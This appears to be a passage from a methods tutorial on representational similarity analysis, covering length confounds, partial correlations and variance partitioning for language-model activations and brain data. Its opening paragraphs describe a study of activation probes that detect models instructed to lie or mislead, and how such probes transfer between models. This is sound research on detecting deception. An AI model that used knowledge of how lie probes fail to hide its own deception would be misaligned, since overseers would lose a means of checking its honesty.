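Padding closed about a quarter of the gap. Nyoma concludes that the rest is due to deception and not length. But this filler is a weak control for this measure, because the padded prompts have as many tokens as the lie prompts but less variety. Copies of the same word probably have similar activations, so they add rows to the matrix without adding many new directions, while the different words in the role-playing instruction do add directions.

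A better comparison would replace the filler with an instruction of similar length and wording that asks for the truth. Another of Nyoma's experiments comes close to this. The model played a game in which it had to mislead its opponent or, in the control, help a teammate, with prompts of nearly equal length. The lie again had the higher residual rank for every fact, 24 of 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 of 11 in Phi-3-mini.

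Elsewhere in the study, the filler seems to have changed the geometry. Nyoma trained a probe for lies on one model and applied it to others, describing each activation by its similarity to those of 48 shared reference prompts. A probe trained on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.96 on Phi-3 before padding and nearly 0 afterward, which means it then ranked honest answers above lies. Padding also increased the distance between Phi-3's honest and deceptive activations to 0.35, compared with about 0.10 in the other models. Nyoma reports the Phi-3 result as unresolved, because the original transfer may have depended on length or the filler may have disrupted Phi-3's activations.

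Researchers can test whether filler itself changes the activations by giving the model the same prompt with and without it. If the filler moves the activations as far as the condition under study does, the padded comparison is hard to interpret. Researchers can also repeat the analysis with a second kind of filler, because the choice of filler can matter. In Liu's experiments with MMLU questions, whitespace lowered accuracy far more than neutral text of the same length.

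### How matching narrows the result

A matched set represents only the items for which a match exists. PopQA questions are mostly short and MATH-500 problems are mostly long, so matching on length keeps the longest questions and the shortest problems. Short math problems may also be easier than most, in which case matching makes the two groups less typical in difficulty.

Matching also separates features that normally occur together. Rare words in ordinary text tend to be longer and are more often capitalized, and Makou and colleagues removed both differences, so they limit their conclusions to frequency under controlled conditions. Results from their word lists are good evidence about frequency itself, but weaker evidence about how a model handles rare words in practice.

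An RSA score can fall after matching even if the surface feature never contributed to it. As in the earlier example about word frequency and knowledge, suppose two scores each combine a shared component with an equal amount of noise, so that they correlate at 0.50. If the matched items are more alike and this halves the variance of the shared component, the correlation drops to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, even though the model and the way its behavior depends on the shared component haven't changed. The scores for both the full set and the matched set are therefore worth reporting, along with how much the activation distances vary in each.

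### Checking the whole distribution

Many researchers check a match with a *t*-test and treat a nonsignificant result as proof that the conditions are equal. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) found 86 articles in the neurolinguistics journal *Brain & Language* that described known properties of their materials. Of these, 58 applied significance tests to those properties, and 47 of the 58 treated a nonsignificant result as evidence of a match.

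A significance test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a wider population, but a researcher who has measured the length of every item already knows how much the conditions differ. The researcher needs to judge whether that difference could affect the results. The test can also miss large differences in small sets. If two conditions have 10 prompts each, with average lengths of 20 and 24 tokens and a standard deviation of 6 in both, the *t*-test gives *t* = 1.49 and *p* = .15, which is not significant. Yet if lengths follow a normal distribution, a classifier that uses only length would have an AUROC of about 0.68. In a set of many thousands of prompts, a difference too small to matter could be significant.

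Matching the average of a surface feature is not enough either, as the earlier comparison of refined and control phrases showed. Suppose every prompt in one condition has 30 tokens, while half the prompts in the other have 10 and half have 50, so both conditions average 30. Activations averaged over tokens would still be more scattered in the second condition, because their noise depends on 1 divided by the length, which averages 0.060 there and 0.033 in the first.

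Plotting the two distributions on the same axes shows this. Researchers can also measure the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, across all lengths, between the shares of prompts in each condition at or below that length. It is 0 for identical distributions and 0.5 in this example. They can also train a classifier on length alone, as Nabi did, but it must be able to learn more than a single cutoff. No single cutoff could classify more than 75% of these prompts correctly, but checking whether a prompt has exactly 30 tokens would classify them all correctly.

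These checks, too, should use the model's own token counts. Devbunova matched prompts by character count, so prompts with answer options and line breaks can still differ in token count from prompts without them. In a crossed design, researchers need to check all the groups and repeat the check whenever they drop items. For example, keeping only the items a model answers correctly will undo the match if the model answers more of the short prompts correctly in one condition than in the other.

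## Holding surface features constant with partial RSA

Even a carefully matched set usually leaves some variation in length or frequency, and many researchers work with prompts they can't rewrite. Partial RSA adjusts for this variation by correlating only the parts of the activation and behavior matrices that the surface features do not predict. It has four steps:

1. Build a distance matrix for each surface feature, with the items in the same order as in the activation and behavior matrices.
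2. Take the entries above the diagonal of every matrix. For a Spearman correlation, replace them with their ranks.
3. Fit one linear regression that predicts the activation distances from the feature distances, and another that predicts the behavior distances from them.
4. Subtract the predictions from the actual values, and compute Pearson's correlation between the two sets of residuals.

If length is the only feature controlled for, a pair has a positive activation residual when its activations are farther apart than its lengths would predict. A positive partial correlation means that the responses to such pairs also tend to differ more than the pairs' lengths would predict.

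With a single feature, the three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate the result. If *A*, *B* and *L* stand for the activation, behavior and length matrices, the partial correlation is

$$r_{AB\cdot L}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AL}\,r_{BL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AL}^2)(1-r_{BL}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that length alone would produce, and the denominator rescales the result to the variation left in each matrix. In the earlier example with three matrices, activations and behavior correlated at 0.40, activations and length at 0.60, and behavior and length at 0.50:

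$$r_{AB\cdot L}=\frac{0.40-0.60\times0.50}{\sqrt{0.64\times0.75}}=\frac{0.10}{0.69}=0.14$$

The adjustment can also raise a score. If length had correlated at 0.60 with activation distances but not at all with behavior, the result would have been 0.40/√0.64, or 0.50, because holding length constant would have removed variation in the activation distances that was unrelated to behavior.

To control for several features at once, software usually inverts the table of correlations among all the matrices. If *P* is the inverse, the partial correlation between matrices A and B is −*P*<sub>AB</sub>/√(*P*<sub>AA</sub>*P*<sub>BB</sub>), which equals the correlation of the residuals. For a Spearman version, the distances have to be ranked first, because regressing the raw distances and then ranking the residuals gives a different answer.

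### Building the length matrix

The usual entry in the length matrix for two prompts of *m* and *n* tokens is |log *m* − log *n*|. This is a sensible default, but the regression can remove only the influence of length that the matrix captures. In the example with four messages about cooking and tax, each activation distance was half the difference in token count. A matrix of raw differences predicts those distances perfectly and leaves nothing to correlate. On a logarithmic scale, the six pairs differ by 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1 doublings. Holding that matrix constant leaves a partial correlation of 0.997, barely below the original 0.999, even though length determines everything in the example. A researcher who is unsure which scale fits can include both matrices.

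Length differences, on any scale, also fail to capture the effect in Mitra and Kumar's approximation, which puts the averaged activations of short texts farther apart than those of long texts. The relative distances in the earlier table were 0.100 for two texts of 10 tokens, 0.055 for one of 10 and one of 100, and 0.010 for two of 100. A set with ten prompts of each length has as many short pairs as long ones, so the pairs with no difference in length have an average distance of 0.055, the same as the mixed pairs. The length-difference matrix therefore has a correlation of 0 with distances that depend only on length. If behavior followed the same pattern, the RSA score would be 1, and holding the length difference constant would leave it at 1. The pair's average length (10, 55 or 100 tokens) has a correlation of −1 with these distances, so adding it to the regression removes the whole effect.

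Psychologists face the same choice when they use RSA to compare people instead of stimuli. *Trait-relevant movies amplify neuroticism-associated brain responses* tests three models of how a personality trait could relate to brain activity, including "nearest neighbors" and "Anna Karenina". In the nearest neighbors model, people with similar scores have similar brain activity, so the difference between two people's scores is a suitable measure. In the Anna Karenina model, high scorers resemble one another but low scorers do not. Score differences cannot capture this, and *A Neural Signature of the Bias Toward Self-Focus* uses the average of the two people's ranks instead.

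*Mapping neural activity patterns to contextualized fearful facial expressions* uses the lower or the higher of the two scores in a pair. With prompt length, the lower value is large only if both prompts are long, and the higher value is small only if both are short. The lower value is therefore a better choice than the average if only long prompts resemble one another, and the higher value is better if only short ones do.

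### A length effect that differences missed

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, found such an effect in brain scans. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18. Each group started from a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Other sentences in the group added details, replaced words, or swapped the roles so that the director brought the cameraman. Thirty people read every sentence four times in a scanner, and about 500 others rated how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning.

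Fodor and colleagues compared the scans with several models of sentence meaning, using partial Spearman correlations that held the difference in sentence length constant. Across all 5,778 pairs, the models did about equally well in the brain's language network, except for a graph model, which did better. The 918 pairs within groups were a harder test, because sentences from different groups have different words and even a model that ignores word order can tell them apart.

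| Model | Brain activity | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors grouped by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The negative scores are partly due to the design. Adding details to a sentence lowers the proportion of words it shares with the original but keeps most of the meaning, while swapping roles keeps the words and changes the meaning. Within a group, pairs that share more words therefore tend to share less meaning. Human ratings had almost zero correlation with brain activity on these pairs, so a model that matched the ratings would not necessarily match brain activity.

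After the adjustment, the brain matrices still had a strong grid pattern. Two long sentences produced similar activity, whatever they were about, but pairs of short or medium sentences did not. The difference matrix could not remove this pattern because it gives two long sentences the same value as two short ones. When Fodor and colleagues also controlled for the length of the shorter sentence in each pair, the six groups became visible, most clearly in the language network. The comparison of the models changed little, so the length effect they had missed had not produced the main result.

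#### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer argued that a model could match the brain for reasons unrelated to sentence structure, such as length, spelling or shared words. Fodor and colleagues replied that they had adjusted for length and that the design controlled for shared words. They had not controlled for spelling separately, but expected it to correlate closely with shared words.

Another reviewer pointed out that the graph model matched the visual cortex best, even with length held constant. This suggested that the model's success came partly from the printed form of the sentences, not only from their meaning. In the revision, Fodor and colleagues added a control matrix made from visual cortex activity, averaged over participants. The transformers' scores fell sharply, even across all pairs, where they dropped below those of both the graph and role-based models. In Llama 3, the best-matching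 layer for all pairs moved from layer 2 to around layer 28. The scores of the graph and role-based models fell much less, although the reviewer noted that they also declined outside the visual cortex.

With this control, researchers don't have to list the visual features or decide how each one affects the distances. But readers take in written words through the visual cortex, so its activity is partly a mediator, and holding it constant could remove some of the processing under study. This makes the test strict, and the graph and role-based models passed it. The transformers' drop is harder to interpret, because it could come from removing a confound or from removing real signal.

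For language models, an untrained network can serve as a similar catch-all control, and it is not a mediator. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares language models with brain activity in a regression that includes matrices for an untrained model, stimulus length and experimental block. An untrained network receives the same tokens as the trained one but has learned nothing about them. Its distances can therefore reflect length, position and shared words, including effects the researcher did not think to measure.

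### Which matrices to include

Adjusting for surface features makes little difference if the stimuli are already well matched. Iaia and colleagues, whose work on 40 German nouns appeared earlier, asked whether people and language models both organize words by concreteness, or how closely a word relates to the senses. They matched eight concrete and eight abstract nouns on frequency, length and spelling. Another 16 were either frequent or rare but matched on concreteness, and the last eight were typical of the larger set the words came from.

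In the odd-one-out task, 40 people each judged 247 of the 9,880 possible sets of three words. They later rated the words for concreteness. The concreteness matrix contained the absolute differences between the average ratings. Iaia and colleagues correlated it with each model's distances, then held matrices for frequency, length and spelling constant.

| Model | Correlation with concreteness | With surface features held constant |
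|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| word2vec | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| BERT base | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| BERT large | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The partial correlation between people's judgments and concreteness was 0.53. With concreteness held constant, the judgments did not correlate with any of the three surface features. This is good evidence that these features do not explain the role of concreteness in these 40 words. It is weaker evidence that they would not matter elsewhere, because the words had only five to nine letters. Iaia and colleagues suggest that this limited variation may explain why removing such features had so little effect.

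The spelling matrix also doesn't control for whether two words are spelled alike. It compares their OLD20, the average number of single-letter edits that separate a word from its 20 closest neighbors in a large word list. Two words with equally unusual spellings have an OLD20 difference of zero even if they share no letters. This matters for BERT and GPT-2, which often split words into pieces. Iaia and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces, so two words could be close just because they share a piece.

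A direct comparison of the two spellings would capture this better. Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality in the semantic network*, used the number of edits needed to turn one phrase into the other. They combined brain scans of 85 people from four earlier studies, in which participants read two-word phrases such as "ski jacket". To find out how the brain combines the two meanings, they tested several ways of combining the words' vectors, including adding them and multiplying them element by element. In each partial RSA, they held five matrices constant:

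| Matrix | Distance between two phrases |
|---|---|
| Scanning run | 0 if the phrases appeared in the same run, otherwise 1 |
| Spelling | Number of single-letter edits |
| Frequency of the first word | Absolute difference in log frequency |
| Frequency of the second word | Absolute difference in log frequency |
| Concreteness | Absolute difference in the phrase's average rating |

The run matrix controls for similarities that come from the recording session rather than the phrases. Researchers who collect prompts from several datasets or templates can control for the source with the same kind of matrix.

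Concreteness is part of a word's meaning, so holding it constant makes the test more conservative. But when estimating the brain's response to each phrase, Ciapparelli and colleagues left out conditions such as whether the phrase made sense, because including them could have removed some of the semantic information they were looking for.

With the five matrices held constant, the multiplied vectors matched activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in language (*Z* = 2.30, *p* = .011, against a threshold of .0125). The match also appeared in the 23 people who only had to spot repeated words (*Z* = 2.21, *p* = .014). Ciapparelli and colleagues conclude that this region combines meanings automatically.

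However, the main analysis did not hold the added vectors constant, and these came close to the threshold in the same region (*Z* = 2.00, *p* = .023). The five control matrices account for surface features and concreteness, but not for the possibility that the region represents both words at once without combining them. A follow-up analysis controlled for the models without combination and found no significant match anywhere, but it used only 45 familiar phrases and about half of the participants, so it may have been too small to detect one.

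A partial correlation rules out only the explanations whose matrices are in the regression. For questionnaires, one rival explanation is that people answer two items alike because the items use similar words. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) derives relationships among questionnaire items from participants' language and compares them with correlations among the participants' answers, holding constant the similarity of the items' wording. It measures this similarity with text embeddings, which also capture meaning, so the adjustment probably removes more than the effect of shared words.

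### Errors in measuring the surface feature

The main objection to statistical control is that it only partly removes a poorly measured confound. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate this in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and they correlate at 0.49. The correlation falls to −0.02 when recorded temperature is held constant, but only to 0.33 when the control is people's ratings of how hot it felt. Out of 10,000 such simulations, 92% produced a statistically significant partial correlation, even though ice cream had no effect on deaths.

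The ratings in this example have a reliability of 0.40. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the quantity of interest; the rest is random error. A measurement with reliability ρ correlates at √ρ with the true quantity.

Consider a confound whose true distance matrix correlates at 0.7 with activation distances and at 0.6 with behavior distances. It fully explains their correlation of 0.42, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The researcher has only a proxy with a reliability of 0.7, which correlates at √0.7, or 0.837, with the true matrix. Its correlations with activations and behavior are therefore 0.586 and 0.502, and the partial correlation is

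$$\frac{0.42-0.586\times0.502}{\sqrt{(1-0.343)(1-0.252)}}=\frac{0.126}{0.701}=0.18$$

The correct answer is zero. Other values of reliability give the following results.

| Reliability of the proxy | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 |

More data makes this mistake more likely, because the leftover correlation stays the same size while the estimate becomes more precise. For a confound that correlates at 0.2 with both variables, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that an analyst with 30,000 observations would wrongly find an effect 25% of the time at a reliability of 0.8 and 76% of the time at 0.4, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%.

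Random error in the activation or behavior distances is less serious. It shrinks their correlations with each other and with the confound, which weakens real effects without creating false ones.

Token counts from the model's own tokenizer have no measurement error, so this problem mainly affects features such as word frequency and difficulty. RSA makes the problem worse because a difference between two noisy values contains the errors of both. Suppose published word counts correlate at 0.90 with the counts in a model's training data, and the logarithms of both are normally distributed. The published counts then have a reliability of 0.81, but the two matrices of absolute differences correlate at only 0.78, which gives the published matrix a reliability of 0.60. In the example above, holding the published matrix constant would leave a partial correlation of 0.22.

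#### Better measurements and several proxies

The most direct remedy is to measure the feature more accurately, for example by counting words in the training data where it is available. Another is to average several proxies. If two proxies each have a reliability of 0.7 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.82, and the leftover correlation in the example falls from 0.18 to 0.11. With three proxies it falls to 0.08. Word counts from different published lists would probably help less, because the lists may differ from the training data in similar ways.

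Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the confound as an unobserved variable and estimate its reliability from how well the proxies agree. They compared these models with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had taken two personality tests. The tests' scales for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are supposed to measure the same traits. In ordinary regression, the two scales for each trait still appeared to make separate contributions to many behaviors, but in the structural models they almost never did.

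The correction requires much more data. In their simulations with a strong confound, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% probability took about 200 observations if the confound was measured perfectly, 400 at a reliability of 0.8 and 2,300 at 0.4. These figures assume independent observations, so a researcher can't use the number of pairs in a distance matrix as the sample size.

#### Sensitivity analysis with one proxy

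With only one proxy, the data do not reveal its reliability, but a researcher can work out how the result depends on it. Replacing the true confound's correlations with the proxy's correlations divided by √ρ gives

$$r_{AB\cdot C}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AL}\,r_{BL}/\rho}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AL}^2/\rho)(1-r_{BL}^2/\rho)}}$$

Here *L* is the measured matrix and *C* is the true confound. The corrected values below are for the running example, in which the ordinary adjustment reduced 0.40 to 0.14.

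| Assumed reliability of the length matrix | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.05 |

The remaining correlation disappears if the length matrix has a reliability of 0.75, meaning it correlates at 0.87 with a matrix that fully captures the influence of length. Even with exact token counts, the correlation can be lower than that, because the matrix may use the wrong scale. In the four-message example, controlling for raw length differences would have removed the whole effect, but the matrix of logarithmic differences correlated with them at only 0.81.

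## Dividing explained variance between activations and surface features

In the running example with three distance matrices, the partial correlation of 0.14 measures the link between activations and behavior that remains after adjusting for length. Variance partitioning shows how much of the behavior is explained by length and how much could be explained by either predictor, which the partial correlation does not show. The researcher fits a regression with each set of predictors alone and another with the sets together, then compares the results.

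Each regression predicts the behavior distances, and its R² is the share of their variance that it explains. With a single predictor, R² is the squared correlation, so length alone explains 0.50² = 0.250 and activations alone explain 0.40² = 0.160. With both predictors, the three correlations again determine the result:

$$R^2_{A+L}=\frac{r_{AB}^2+r_{BL}^2-2\,r_{AB}\,r_{BL}\,r_{AL}}{1-r_{AL}^2}=\frac{0.160+0.250-0.240}{0.64}=0.266$$

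Subtraction gives the parts.

| Part | Calculation | Share of the variance in behavior distances |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to activations | 0.266 − 0.250 | 0.016 |
| Unique to length | 0.266 − 0.160 | 0.106 |
| Shared | 0.160 + 0.250 − 0.266 | 0.144 |
| Unexplained | 1 − 0.266 | 0.734 |

The unique R² of 0.016 and the partial correlation of 0.14 both measure the relationship that remains after controlling for length, but on different scales. Length leaves 0.75 of the variance unexplained, and the square root of 0.016/0.75 is about 0.14. Effects look smaller as R² than as correlations, so it helps to know which one a paper reports.

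### Why the shared part belongs to neither predictor

Either predictor alone can explain the shared 0.144 of the variance, so neither adds it once the other is in the regression. This shared portion is 90% of what activations explain on their own. Researchers could attribute it to either length or the activations. The regression can't show which attribution is correct because it uses only the three correlations, and different causes can produce the same three.

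For example, long prompts might shift the activations and separately make the model's answers more cautious. The shared part would then be an artifact of length. Alternatively, the answers might depend on how technical a prompt is, which the activations encode, and technical prompts might happen to be longer. The shared part would then come from a real link between activations and behavior. If both cases produce correlations of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50, their partitions are identical.

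Some researchers add predictors one at a time and report the gain in R² at each step, but the gains depend on the order. Activations add 0.016 if they are entered after length and 0.160 if they are entered first. Splitting the shared variance evenly would give them 0.088, but nothing in the data supports an even split. To show that activations explain variance that surface features don't, a researcher should enter the surface features first and rely only on the gain from adding activations.

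The unique part for activations can still be too large if the measurement of the surface feature is noisy. In the earlier example, where a confound fully explains a correlation of 0.42, controlling for a proxy with a reliability of 0.7 would give activations a unique part of 0.024 instead of the correct value of zero.

### When the shared part is negative

Suppose the correlation between activations and behavior is 0 and the other two correlations stay the same. Activations alone explain none of the variance in behavior and length alone still explains 0.250, but together they explain 0.250/0.64 = 0.391. The part unique to activations is 0.391 − 0.250 = 0.141, and the shared part is 0 + 0.250 − 0.391 = −0.141.

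Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. A negative shared part means that the predictors explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately, which statisticians call suppression. Here the activation distances follow length but not behavior, so they help identify the variation in length that is irrelevant to behavior. With all three matrices standardized, the regression subtracts that variation by giving activations a negative weight:

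$$\hat{B}=0.78\,L-0.47\,A$$

Among pairs with the same length difference, those whose activations are farther apart tend to have *more* similar behavior, and the partial correlation is −0.43. This contradicts the claim that nearby activations lead to similar behavior. But explained variance has no sign, so this reversed relationship still counts toward the part unique to activations, which is nine times as large as in the running example. Researchers should check the sign of the weight before interpreting a unique part. They can also require all weights to be zero or positive, which would reduce the unique part to zero here.

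The shared part for any two predictors is

$$\text{shared}=\frac{r_{AL}\left[2\,r_{AB}\,r_{BL}-r_{AL}\,(r_{AB}^2+r_{BL}^2)\right]}{1-r_{AL}^2}$$

The shared part of the explained variance is zero when the activation measure and the surface feature are uncorrelated. It can be negative even when both predictors correlate positively with behavior and with each other. For example, if an activation measure correlates at 0.10 with behavior and 0.60 with length, and length correlates at 0.50 with behavior, the shared part is about −0.05. When each set contains several predictors, overlap among some of them can cancel suppression among others, so a shared part near zero doesn't prove that the sets have nothing in common.

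### Three sets of predictors

A researcher may want to separate activations from both length and word frequency. Three sets require seven regressions, one for each set, one for each pair of sets and one for all three. The part unique to A, and the part that A, B and C all share, are

$$\text{unique}_A=R^2_{ABC}-R^2_{BC}$$

$$\text{shared}_{ABC}=R^2_A+R^2_B+R^2_C-R^2_{AB}-R^2_{AC}-R^2_{BC}+R^2_{ABC}$$

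Each additional set of features roughly doubles the number of regressions. Four sets require 15 and six require 63, so most researchers group their features into a few sets.

Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, used this method to study what makes photographs of places seem similar. Twenty people arranged photographs from 30 scene categories on a screen, placing similar ones close together. The researchers predicted the average distances from three matrices. One was based on the actions people said they could perform in each place (its functions), another on the objects they saw there, and the third on the features computed by AlexNet, an image-recognition network.

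Places with similar functions often contain similar objects and look alike, so the researchers chose categories that would keep the correlations among the three matrices low. They drew 10,000 random sets of 30 categories, noted the lowest correlations, and then kept drawing until they found a set with lower correlations than those. The correlations in the final set were between 0.23 and 0.26.

Together, the three matrices explained 50.3% of the variance in the arrangements. The table shows each matrix's unique share as a percentage of that explained variance, alongside results from an earlier study with 311 categories.

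| Unique to | Earlier study, all categories | Earlier study, the 30 selected categories | New arrangements, the 30 selected categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 45.2% | 42.8% | 37.6% |
| Network features | 7.1% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| Objects | 0.3% | 0.003% | 1.4% |

The first two columns use the same people's judgments, but the part unique to network features is four times as large with the selected categories. A partition therefore applies to a particular set of items and can change a great deal with a different set. The part shared by all three matrices was 27.4% in the earlier study and 8.4% in the new one, a drop that Groen and colleagues attribute to their selection of categories. Choosing prompts in which length and activation distances are less correlated should likewise reduce the shared variance.

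A large share of the explained variance can be a small share of the total variance. In one brain region, functions had the largest unique share of the explained variance, 41.5%, but all three matrices together explained much less there than in the other regions. That region's distance matrices correlated at only 0.06 between two groups of participants who saw different photographs of the same categories. Objects had a statistically significant partial correlation with the arrangements, although they uniquely explained only 1.4% of the explained half of the variance, or 0.7% of the total.

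Sometimes the shared variance is the main finding. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, tested three theories of what the brain's scene-selective areas represent. They scanned four people viewing 1,386 photographs and predicted the brain responses from simple image patterns, from the distance to the main objects, and from the kinds of objects present. All three sets of features predicted the responses, but they explained largely the same variance, and each uniquely explained only a small part. Lescroart and colleagues concluded there was no good basis for preferring any of the theories.

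Two sets of predictors can be correlated without explaining any of the same variance in behavior. Suppose one direction in a model's activations encodes prompt length, but behavior depends only on other directions and is unrelated to length. Length and activations are then correlated, but length explains none of the variance in behavior that the activations explain.

### Scoring the regressions on held-out data

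Adding a predictor to an ordinary regression never lowers R² on the data used to fit it, and even random noise usually raises it. The increase is negligible when the predictor is a single distance matrix with thousands of pairs, but very large when researchers predict responses directly from activations. Each activation in the language model GPT2-XL has 1,600 numbers, so an ordinary regression could fit any set of responses to 384 sentences perfectly. Researchers therefore fit the regressions on part of the data and compute R² on the rest, usually repeating this with different splits.

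A unique part can also be negative on held-out data. This means that adding the predictor made the predictions worse, typically because the regression fit noise. A negative shared part is a different problem, since it can occur even with unlimited data.

Dima, Tomita and colleagues (2022), in *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, partitioned variance this way with three-second videos of everyday actions. People arranged the videos by similarity, with 152 videos in one experiment and 65 in another. The researchers sorted ten features into three groups:

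- visual features, such as whether the scene was indoors
- action features, such as which body parts were involved
- social-affective features, such as how pleasant the events looked

In each of 100 random splits, they fitted the seven regressions to half of the data and scored the predictions on the other half by squared rank correlation. This score is not literally a share of variance, but it allows the same subtractions. The social-affective features had the largest unique part, more than twice that of either other group in the first experiment and six times in the second. Shared variance was not significant in either experiment.

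These splits divided the similarity judgments or the participants, so the same videos appeared on both sides. They protect against fitting the quirks of particular judges, but they don't show that the result would hold for new videos. Dima and colleagues had also narrowed 17 features to ten, outside the splits, by checking which ones correlated with the same judgments.

Their results could also have depended on how they grouped the features. The number of people in a video, for example, could count as visual or social. They tried several other groupings, including one that combined all the visual and action features, and the four social-affective features still explained more variance than that group. Researchers working with language models can run the same check on borderline features such as punctuation, which is partly layout and partly content.

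Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, can also attribute to activations some of the variance that length explains. Length is one number and an activation is thousands, and applying the same penalty to all their weights can prevent the regression from making full use of length. Banded ridge regression avoids this by giving each set of predictors its own penalty. Lescroart and colleagues had few enough features to use ordinary regression, and did so partly because penalties make it harder to divide the variance. With a penalty, two regressions can differ in how strongly they shrink the weights as well as in their predictors.

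### Untrained language models and brain recordings

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues used the activations of 43 language models to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening to text. GPT2-XL predicted it best. Untrained models with random weights also did surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that the transformer architecture itself might make a model's computations more like the brain's.

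*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler explanation using the same data. The study concentrated on brain scans of people who read short passages one sentence at a time, with 384 sentences in one experiment and 243 in the other. The researchers fitted a regression for each of the seven possible combinations of three feature sets: the number of words in each sentence, the sentence's position in the passage, and the activations of an untrained GPT2-XL. In both experiments, the two surface features, length and position, together predicted held-out brain activity better than any other combination, including all three sets.

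An untrained network encodes a sentence's position and length for mechanical reasons. GPT2-XL adds a different vector to the input at each position, and even random vectors give sentences at the same point in a passage similar activations. A step in its first layer also turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activations over each sentence, so longer sentences accumulated more of this positive component.

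To measure the overlap, they calculated how much of the variance explained by a model's activations (*A*) the simpler predictors (*S*) also explain:

$$\text{share accounted for}=1-\frac{R^2_{S+A}-R^2_S}{R^2_A}$$

The result is the variance the activations share with the surface features, divided by all the variance the activations explain. In the running example it is 0.144/0.160, or 90%. For the untrained GPT2-XL, length and position accounted for 98.4% of the variance the activations explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added more complex predictors step by step.

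| Simpler predictors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus word vectors that ignore context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Only the first row concerns surface features. The second row shows that most of the trained model's success requires no information about how words combine in context. It doesn't show that this success was an artifact, because word vectors carry meaning. The totals were small because brain scans are noisy. GPT2-XL alone explained 3.2% of the variance in the first experiment and 3.7% in the second.

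Feghhi and colleagues made two choices that affect these percentages. For each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue), they used whichever combination of predictors scored best on the test data. This prevents a poor joint fit from hiding how much a predictor can explain, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. They also set negative R² values to zero before averaging over voxels. A model that scores 0.04 in one voxel and −0.04 in another would otherwise average 0, but under this rule it averages 0.02.

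#### How shuffled splits reversed the result

Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test data at random, so sentences from the same passage often appeared in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so measurements taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues built a set of predictors that encodes only which passage a sentence belongs to and which sentences are near it. With shuffled splits, these predictors outperformed GPT2-XL and accounted for 81.5% of the variance it explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. These predictors cannot predict anything when whole passages are held out.

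The choice of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL looked most like the brain. Early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, while middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Studies of language models face a similar risk when prompts share a template or come from the same conversation.

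#### What followed

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, reviewed a later version of this work and agreed about shuffled splits, but warned against generalizing from three small and unusual datasets. Many other studies had held out continuous stretches of text, and some had controlled for word rate since at least 2016. Nastase also asked how many voxels had negative values set to zero, and worried that selecting voxels from areas with consistently high activity during sentences might favor simple predictors such as position.

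The published version, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), covers all three datasets and more than 40 models. Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. They accounted for over 80% of what the trained model explained, with word vectors added in the one dataset where they helped. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these datasets and say they have not found a failure of the whole field. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one had shuffled its splits. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) also found that controls explained apparent matches between language models and brain data.

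Hadidi and colleagues also caution that the variance explained by both position and GPT2-XL could reflect position, linguistic content or both. In one dataset, people read eight-word sentences one word at a time, and activity at many electrodes rose from word to word as they built up the meaning. Position predicts this rise, but a measure of how much of the sentence the reader has understood would predict it too. The result for untrained models is easier to interpret, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about language.

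### Word associations and activations in eight models

The study of word associations by Schiekiera and colleagues is closer to the running example because it compares language models' behavior with their own activations. Its forced-choice RSA score was 0.43. Other sources also predicted the activations, so the researchers tested how much predictive power behavior added beyond those sources.

They predicted activation similarity from behavior, whereas the running example predicts behavior from activations. Reversing the direction changes the unique part, though not the partial correlation. In the running example, behavior would have a unique part of 0.013 when predicting activation distances from behavior and length, compared with 0.016 for activations when predicting behavior.

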